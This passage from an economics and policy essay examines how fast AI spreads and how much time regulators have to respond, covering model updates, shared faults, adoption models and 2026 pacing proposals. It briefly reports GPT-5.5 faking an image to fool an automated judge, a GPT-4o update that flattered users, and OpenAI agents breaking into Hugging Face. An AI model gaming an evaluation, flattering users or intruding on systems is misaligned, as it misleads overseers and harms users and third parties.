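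This route avoids reorganisation but has its own delays. A new insurer needs a licence, financial reserves and customers. If AI-based insurers start with 1% of the market and double their share every year, they will take more than five and a half years to reach half of it. Newcomers could grow much faster in software, where a company needs no licence and can sell worldwide. Established firms can also buy a successful newcomer or copy its methods.

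Some established firms face few of the usual obstacles. A company like OpenAI, which builds the model, employs programmers and controls its own computers, can deepen its use very quickly. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, valued OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices the company charges customers. Twelve monthly doublings would multiply that value by about 4,000, so the pace cannot last long, but it shows how suddenly depth of use can rise inside a firm.

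New firms are harder to oversee in one respect, because they may have no way to work without AI. If its model proves faulty, an old insurer that has just automated its claims can still call back its clerks for a while. An insurer founded around AI has no former clerks to call back, so the time for oversight ends when it opens for business.

### When an update changes every customer at once

When firms use an AI model over the internet, its supplier can replace it overnight, whereas an electric motor in a 1910 factory stayed the same until the owner replaced it. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT, which then had about 700 million weekly users, and removed GPT-4o from the choices. Many users objected, and the next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back.

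An adoption survey would not have recorded this change, because a firm that used ChatGPT on 6 August was still using it on 8 August, although its staff were working with a different system. The switch was not automatic for companies that had built GPT-4o into their own software. They could keep using it, because a developer usually names a particular model in each request and the supplier continues to run that model until retiring it. An update therefore reaches a chatbot used by a marketing department sooner than software built on a particular model, such as an insurer's claims system.

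Updates can also make deeper use possible. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 was available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services the day it was released, so a firm with an account at one of them needed no new supplier to try it. If a future model could do a clerk's whole job, existing customers would all get access at the same time, though each would still have to decide whether to rely on it. An update cannot reach firms without an AI supplier, which were about three quarters of US firms in October 2026.

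Authorities can use the same channel to withdraw a model. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the American government placed export controls on it. The controls barred Anthropic from serving anyone who was not a US citizen, including its own non-citizen employees (Patro, 2026, *Fable is not a useful model*). Anthropic had no practical way to check every user's citizenship, so it withdrew the model from everyone. No authority could have removed a machine from thousands of factories that quickly. But any firm that had come to rely on the model in those three days would have lost it until Anthropic restored it on 1 July.

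The restored version of Fable 5 had a new filter that diverted seemingly security-related requests to another model. On one set of debugging tasks, Fable 5's score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Saxton (2026) notes in *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* that only three of the twelve tasks in that run reached Fable, and that the test counted every diverted request as a failure. Customers could therefore get different results even though the model itself was no less capable. An evaluator who tests a model without its filters can miss this kind of change.

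### Shared faults

When many firms use one model, they share its mistakes. Suppose 20 insurers each use a different claims model, and each model has a 5% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. On average, one insurer a year is affected. If the faults are independent, the chance that five or more insurers have one in the same year is about 0.3%. If all 20 use the same model, the average is still one a year, but there is a 5% chance each year that all of them have the fault at once, leaving customers with no unaffected insurer to turn to.

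A shared fault can also be harder to notice. A regulator can spot an insurer that pays 8% less than its rivals for the same damage by comparing their payments, but this doesn't work if every insurer's model makes the same error. The regulator would then have to compare current payments with those made before the insurers adopted their models, or pay independent experts to assess a sample of claims.

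Buying AI models from different suppliers may only partly prevent companies from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, examined more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models often learn from similar text by similar methods, so two insurers with different suppliers could still underpay the same customers.

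Using one AI to check another has a related weakness, because the checker can overrate newer models. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to match human scores for older models. It gave two newer models success rates of about 18% and 19%, while human judges gave them 6% and 8%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom, although its actual 3D model was crude. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right program, and AI agents were still weak at that sort of work.

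The supplier of a shared closed model can at least correct it for everyone, as OpenAI did in April 2025. On 25 April it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with bad ideas. Some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for flattery. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

Withdrawing a faulty update does not undo its effects, however. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers could not restart, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights over the following days. If a claims model shared by insurers had been underpaying people for months, its supplier could perhaps replace it in a day, but each insurer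 would still have to work out which customers it had underpaid and by how much.

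## How much time there is, and what would lengthen it

In August 2025, OpenAI changed the standard model for about 700 million ChatGPT users in one day. By contrast, it took almost four years after ChatGPT's release for 25% of American firms to adopt AI. The time authorities have to respond depends on whether they face an update to a model already in use or adoption by new firms.

The three scenarios below are illustrations, not forecasts. Each starts from an observed speed and supposes that it continues.

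### Three speeds of spread

In the first scenario, adoption among American firms keeps growing at roughly the rate in the Census data, so r is 0.5 a year. Adoption then takes (ln 3)/0.5, or 2.2 years, to go from 25% to 50%. At the faster rate of summer 2026, it would take 1.7 years.

The second scenario is a rush like the one to adopt DeepSeek's R1. The first leading Chinese hospital announced a deployment three weeks after the model's release, and 33 of the top 100 had done so four weeks later. At that pace, half of the top 100 would have announced one about nine weeks after the release. But announcements slowed, and only 48% had made one by late June, so nine weeks is a harsh assumption.

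In the third scenario, a supplier updates a model that firms already use. Every customer whose software is not set to a particular version gets the new one within a day.

The table compares these speeds with response times from earlier sections. In the first scenario, a response is in time if it is complete before adoption reaches 50%.

| Response | Time taken | Adoption by then, from 25% at r = 0.5 | Within a nine-week rush? | Within a day? |
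|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike withdraws a faulty update | 78 minutes | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI begins to restore the earlier GPT-4o | 3 days | 25% | Yes | No |
| Italy restricts DeepSeek's chatbot | 10 days | 25% | Yes | No |
| Outside evaluators test a new model | Up to 4 weeks | 26% | Yes | No |
| OpenAI reports the Medicare breach | 83 days | 27% | No | No |
| METR runs and publishes a workplace trial | 5 months | 29% | No | No |
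| The EU bans nudification apps | 11 months | 35% | No | No |
| Hypothetical authorities apply existing law | 15 months | 38% | No | No |
| China requires clinical validation | 19 months | 42% | No | No |
| Hypothetical authorities make a new rule | 3¼ years | 63% | No | No |
| The EU's first high-risk duties apply | 6.6 years | 90% | No | No |

The clocks start at different points, such as a release, an incident or a bill's proposal, so only large differences mean much.

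If AI spreads at the Census rate, authorities have time for a workplace trial, enforcement of existing law and a narrow new law, but not enough time to notice a fault, study it, negotiate a broad rule and then phase it in.

When time is short, regulators can use only the powers and tests they already have, as Italy did with its data protection law. A health ministry could suspend a use it already licenses or run an existing laboratory test. A workplace trial that began on the day of release would end about three months too late.

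Nobody outside the supplier can respond to an update within a day. Outside evaluators would have to test the new version before customers get it, or customers would have to keep the old version until the tests are finished.

### An earlier deadline, or deeper use

If correction becomes much harder at 20% adoption instead of 50%, perhaps because the largest firms adopt first, the window has already closed for American firms as a whole. Their adoption passed 20% in the spring of 2026. Some industries would still have time. About 12% of manufacturers and 8% of hotels and restaurants used AI at the end of 2025. If r is 0.5 in each industry, manufacturers would reach 20% in early 2027, and hotels and restaurants a year later.

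The earlier deadline matters much less in the faster scenarios. In the rush, the deadline moves from nine weeks to about five and a half, and every response in the table that met the later deadline also meets the earlier one. An update reaches 20% and 50% of its users on the same day.

If depth of use is what matters, the steady scenario leaves far more time. Only about one in 200 American businesses reports that AI has taken over a moderate or large number of its employees' tasks. No consistent data series shows how fast that share is growing. At r = 0.5, it would take about eight years to reach 20% and almost eleven to reach 50%. At r = 1, it would take four years to reach 20% and five to reach 50%. Even then, the hypothetical authorities would finish their new rule before the share reached 20% if they started now, but they might well wait, because the usual adoption surveys do not show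 deep use.

How much time a rush to adopt AI leaves for oversight also depends on how deeply organizations use it. Chinese hospitals that hardly used DeepSeek could still have suspended it easily long after the nine weeks were over. Deeper use also makes a bad update more harmful. In a marketing department's chatbot, a bad update produces some poor emails, while the same update to an insurer's claims model can misprice every claim from the first morning.

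### Why adoption that is hard to undo should start slowly

Even where authorities could slow adoption, doing so would deprive firms and their customers of the benefits in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, worked out how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that may turn out to be harmful.

The model economy has many sectors, each of which uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. With probability μ, the new technology will lead to a "disaster", meaning that it proves to have many harmful uses. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ per year. Each year after that, every sector that uses the new technology causes damage equal to δ times the technology's quality. A sector can stop causing damage by going back to the old technology, but with probability η it can't go back.

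Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. The belief μ falls according to Bayes' rule:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Let O and N be what a sector produces in a year with the old and the new technology. These grow at the rates gO and gN, and ρ is the interest rate at which society discounts the future. The two technologies start out equally good. A sector should switch to the new one when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gO) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − gN)]

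The left side is this year's gain from switching, and the right side is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and traps the sector, multiplied by the loss from being trapped. That loss is the old output the sector gives up permanently, plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example in which μ starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and a sector has an even chance of being trapped. The interest rate is 4%, the old technology improves by 2% a year, and δ ranges from 1 to 5 across sectors. After 30 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 5%. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one would produce $100, a sector with δ = 2 gains $20 this year by switching, against an expected loss of $18, so it should switch. A sector with δ = 3 faces an expected loss of $29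 and should wait.

This is why it is best for AI to spread gradually, starting with the least dangerous sectors and moving to the others as society grows more confident. If every sector adopted AI at once and a disaster came, half of them would be unable to switch back.

If the new technology instead improves by 3.8% a year, the gain from switching in the same sector and year rises from $20 to $72, but the expected loss rises from $18 to $120, so the sector should wait. The expected loss rises this much because of the last term of the formula. At a 4% discount rate, a dollar of yearly damage that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 1/0.014, or $71. If it grows by 3.8%, the present value is 1/0.002, or $500. Delay also forfeits a smaller share of the technology's benefits when most of them lie far in the future.

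The condition gives the following paths for the economy as a whole.

| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Sectors that should have switched, at 2.6% growth | At 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The faster technology is slightly ahead at first because it becomes clearly better than the old one sooner. After that, the larger potential damage outweighs this advantage.

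The number of years means little, because it depends on inputs nobody knows. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20%, for example, by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk. The surprising result about growth also holds only if damage is large. If a sector's damage is smaller than its output, the technology is still worth having even after a disaster, and faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. Someone who thinks AI's harms will be modest can therefore accept the whole model and still want rapid adoption.

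The model is too optimistic about oversight in one respect, because it assumes that every sector that can switch back does so as soon as disaster strikes. Real authorities may need months or years to notice the harm and respond, and the damage would continue in the meantime. This delay strengthens the case for starting slowly.

In this model, unregulated firms adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A separate tax on AI use in each sector would fix both problems, but would require detailed knowledge of the damage in each. A single tax for all sectors slows adoption without changing the order. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) also conclude in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*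 that an unregulated market is unlikely to handle AI's risks in the best way for society.

### What if only use reveals the harm?

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. The economist Joshua Gans rejects this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He calls it "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harm shows up only when people use the technology.

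His model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the probability that the harm comes to light in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. Nobody learns anything without some adoption, and if the whole economy adopts the technology, everybody knows by the second period whether it is harmful.

Suppose full adoption of AI in an industry brings $100 million in benefits per period but has a 35% chance of also causing $300 million in damage per period. Suppose too that money in the second period counts for 90% as much as money in the first. With no chance to learn more about the risk, adoption loses $5 million per period on average (100 − 0.35 × 300), so the industry should not adopt AI.

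If the industry can learn whether AI is harmful only by using it, and can undo adoption, it should adopt fully at once. It expects to lose $5 million in the first period. But there is a 65% chance that AI turns out to be safe, and the industry then keeps the $100 million in the second period. If AI turns out to be harmful, the industry stops using it. The expected total is −5 + 0.9 × 0.65 × 100, or about $54 million.

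If firms cannot undo adoption, full adoption loses almost $10 million. The best choice is then to let 46% of the industry adopt, which gives a fair chance of discovering the harm without locking in every firm. If laboratory tests would find the harm with the same 46% probability before anyone adopts, the industry should wait for the tests.

| How people learn about harm | Adoption can be undone | Adoption cannot be undone |
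|---|---|---|
| Only from use | Adopt fully now ($54 million) | Adopt to 46% ($9 million) |
| From laboratory tests | Wait for the tests ($24 million) | Wait for the tests ($24 million) |

Optimists should also be more careful when adoption cannot be undone. An industry that puts the chance of harm at 30% would adopt fully if it could learn nothing from use. If it can learn from use but cannot undo adoption, it should start at 59% adoption.

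The disagreement is therefore mainly about how people learn about a technology's risks. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread, but they also say early adoption might help society learn, and suggest studying experiments in a few sectors. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work for drugs and building materials, but doubts that they work where people change their behaviour in response to AI, as students or social media users do.

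The evidence in earlier sections supports each side, depending on the harm. Evaluators can find out in a laboratory whether a model can break into a computer network. But METR had to study experienced programmers at work to discover that AI slowed them down, and a hospital could learn only from its own patients that its sepsis tool missed most cases. By Gans's reasoning, marketing departments should go ahead with chatbots, because they can cancel one the day it causes trouble. An insurer's claims department is closer to his irreversible case, where a limited start is best.

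One weakness in Gans's argument is that people learn little from early use of AI unless someone studies the results. More than four months after the first leading Chinese hospital deployed DeepSeek, researchers found no published study of any such hospital's system. Learning by doing also takes time, so early adoption gives regulators useful evidence only if later adopters wait for it. If half of an industry's firms adopt AI within nine weeks of the first adopters, and a workplace trial takes five months, the first adopters' experience comes too late to help the rest.

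In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for a general audience, Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people find harms while they can still limit the damage. In practice, this is close to the gradual path that Acemoglu and Lensman favour.

### Slowing the arrival of stronger models

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Several proposals from 2026 would slow AI development to give these institutions more time.

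The most widely supported proposal for gaining time does not ask for a slowdown yet. On 28 July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz stresses that the letter is about preparing to coordinate later. According to SiliconANGLE, the signatories say the necessary tools do not exist. Developing them would gain no time now, but it could shorten a future response. If governments decided in 2028 to slow AI development and had no way to check whether companies complied, they would first have to develop one.

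Checking matters because of the competition between developers, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. A company gains customers by carrying on when its rivals slow down and loses them by slowing down when its rivals carry on, so each has a reason to carry on even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. OpenAI's Sam Altman said after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face that a slower pace might be necessary to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". In September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), called on the companies to agree immediately on a shared framework for pacing.

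In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, he proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. The speed limit is a wait before a developer may use a new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily begun with 14 days and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the 14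 days could grow over time.

Apollo Research had about 14 days with Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release, and did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment in that time. A period of 60 to 90 days would allow several weeks of outside tests and some follow-up experiments, but would still be too short for a workplace trial.

The wait applies to the developer's own research, so an insurer could still buy the new model on the day of its release. Adoption of existing models would continue, and in the steady scenario it would rise by only about 2 percentage points in 90 days anyway. Repeated waits would have a larger effect. If a developer had to wait 60 to 90 days after each of four successive models before using it to build the next, and did not make up the time elsewhere, the fifth model would arrive 8 to 12 months later. That is about as long as the EU needed for its ban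 on nudification apps.

A wait that binds only American companies would also shrink their lead. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed models by roughly three to seven months. If their developers did not slow down, a three-month wait could use up much of that lead, and defenders would have less time between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it is freely available. But open-weight developers learn partly from the leaders, so they might slow down too. Amodei wants the United States to seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

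On 30 November OpenAI published a different idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on these limits with one another.

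In principle, this suits oversight better than a fixed wait because the developer waits as long as evaluators need to check the safeguards, whether that is 30 days or nine months. But it works only if someone independent decides when the developer has met the condition and the limits can rise. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

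The limits would also need a shared measure. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs By 2027* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity is easy to compare across companies, but it is a poor guide to whether a model can run a claims department or attack a power grid. Pachocki also warns that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs as early as 2027. If that date is right, the companies have at most a year to agree on limits.

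### Slower rollout and reversible updates

Other measures act on adoption itself. Acemoglu and Lensman propose what they call a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors where the potential damage is below a certain level may use the new technology freely and all others must wait until a set date. Unlike a single tax, this can change the order of adoption, so that the most dangerous sectors go last even if they have the most to gain. They see the EU's AI Act, with its stricter duties for high-risk uses, as a similar approach.

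A sector-by-sector rollout would help most in a rush like the one to adopt DeepSeek, when no industry had adopted the model early enough for hospitals to learn from its experience. If a rule made hospitals wait a year, they could learn from several industries that had gone first. The rule would also work for open-weight models, because it would apply to the hospital using the model rather than the company that published it.

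Lessons do not always carry over from one sector to another, though. A year of AI in marketing would not reveal that an insurer's claims model undervalues storm damage. To catch faults like that, regulators would have to stagger adoption within a sector, for instance by letting ten insurers automate their claims while the others wait for the results. Insurance and health regulators could often do this with their existing powers, but nobody has comparable powers over a general-purpose chatbot that people use in every industry.

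Being able to undo an update leaves more time for oversight by postponing the point at which mistakes become hard to correct, though it does not slow adoption. OpenAI could begin restoring the earlier GPT-4o three days after it finished releasing a faulty update because it still had the earlier version. A supplier could promise to keep every old version running for a year, and an insurer could test a new version on last month's claims before switching. With open-weight models, users would have to keep the old copies themselves.

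In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, such measures reduce η, the chance that a sector is trapped. If η falls from one half to one quarter in their example with 2.6% growth, the last sector should switch after about 34 years instead of 43. Gans's model also implies faster adoption, because firms can start earlier if they can undo it. Rules that keep AI reversible should therefore appeal to people who want faster adoption as well as to people who worry about it. But these rules cost money. For example, an insurer that wants to be able to return to its old process has to keep paying some of the clerks whose wages it hoped to save.

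Undoing an update also requires someone to notice the fault. If an insurer underpays its customers for six months before anyone compares the figures, the response takes more than six months, even if the rollback takes only a day.

### The case against extraordinary intervention

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to spread gradually, oppose strong government control over which models companies may release. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary regulation. In their view, an intervention is more extraordinary the more it acts on expected rather than observed harms, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal legislative process.

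Kapoor and Narayanan mainly argue that such control requires a lot of government intervention and gains little time. To limit the spread of nuclear weapons, governments needed a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. They also had the advantage that a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and others can match the best models within months. To hold dangerous capabilities back for longer, governments would have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps limit where researchers may work. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that governments would have to tighten these measures with every new generation of models.

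They also point to the 1990s, when the American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Had the restrictions lasted, the loss would have been large but hard to see, because nobody can count services that were never created. Gans cites a measurable example from medicine, where patenting of implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

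Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Their examples include rewards for people who report security flaws, AI-assisted security tests for schools and hospitals, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These defences work no matter whose model an attacker uses, whereas a ban on releasing models could fail all at once if a breakthrough made training much cheaper.

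The argument is strongest against long-term control of models that criminals might misuse, and weaker against short delays. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that testing before release could give defenders more time if governments do it well, and Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in its browser in a few months. Resilience is also slow to build because it needs laws, budgets and cooperation between many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at all of these and has so far done little. Someone who agrees with them about the need for resilience may therefore still want a delay to allow time to build it.

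The 2026 proposals differ widely on Kapoor and Narayanan's three criteria. Rules for hospitals and insurers fall on the organisations that would cause the harm, and can go through existing regulators. A 60-to-90-day wait would restrict developers on the basis of expected harm, but Amodei wants Congress to pass it as law. The sudden export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from every customer come much closer to what Kapoor and Narayanan fear.

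Another objection is that the companies are asking for rules that would protect them from competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of this. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's latest proposals were poorly received outside the company.

The charge is plausible for some of the proposals. Audits and resident evaluators cost roughly the same for a large developer as for a small one. If they cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, and a company with $500 million would spend 10%. The waiting period, by contrast, most burdens whoever has the strongest model. Anthropic's own delays could be evidence of good faith, although investors did not seem to consider them much of a sacrifice. Parekh notes that the company's shares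 rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

Legislators can reduce the problem by applying the rules only to the most powerful models, as California does with its reporting duties. This spares small developers the cost. But the largest developers would still know more about the models than any official, and would probably help write the tests they have to pass.
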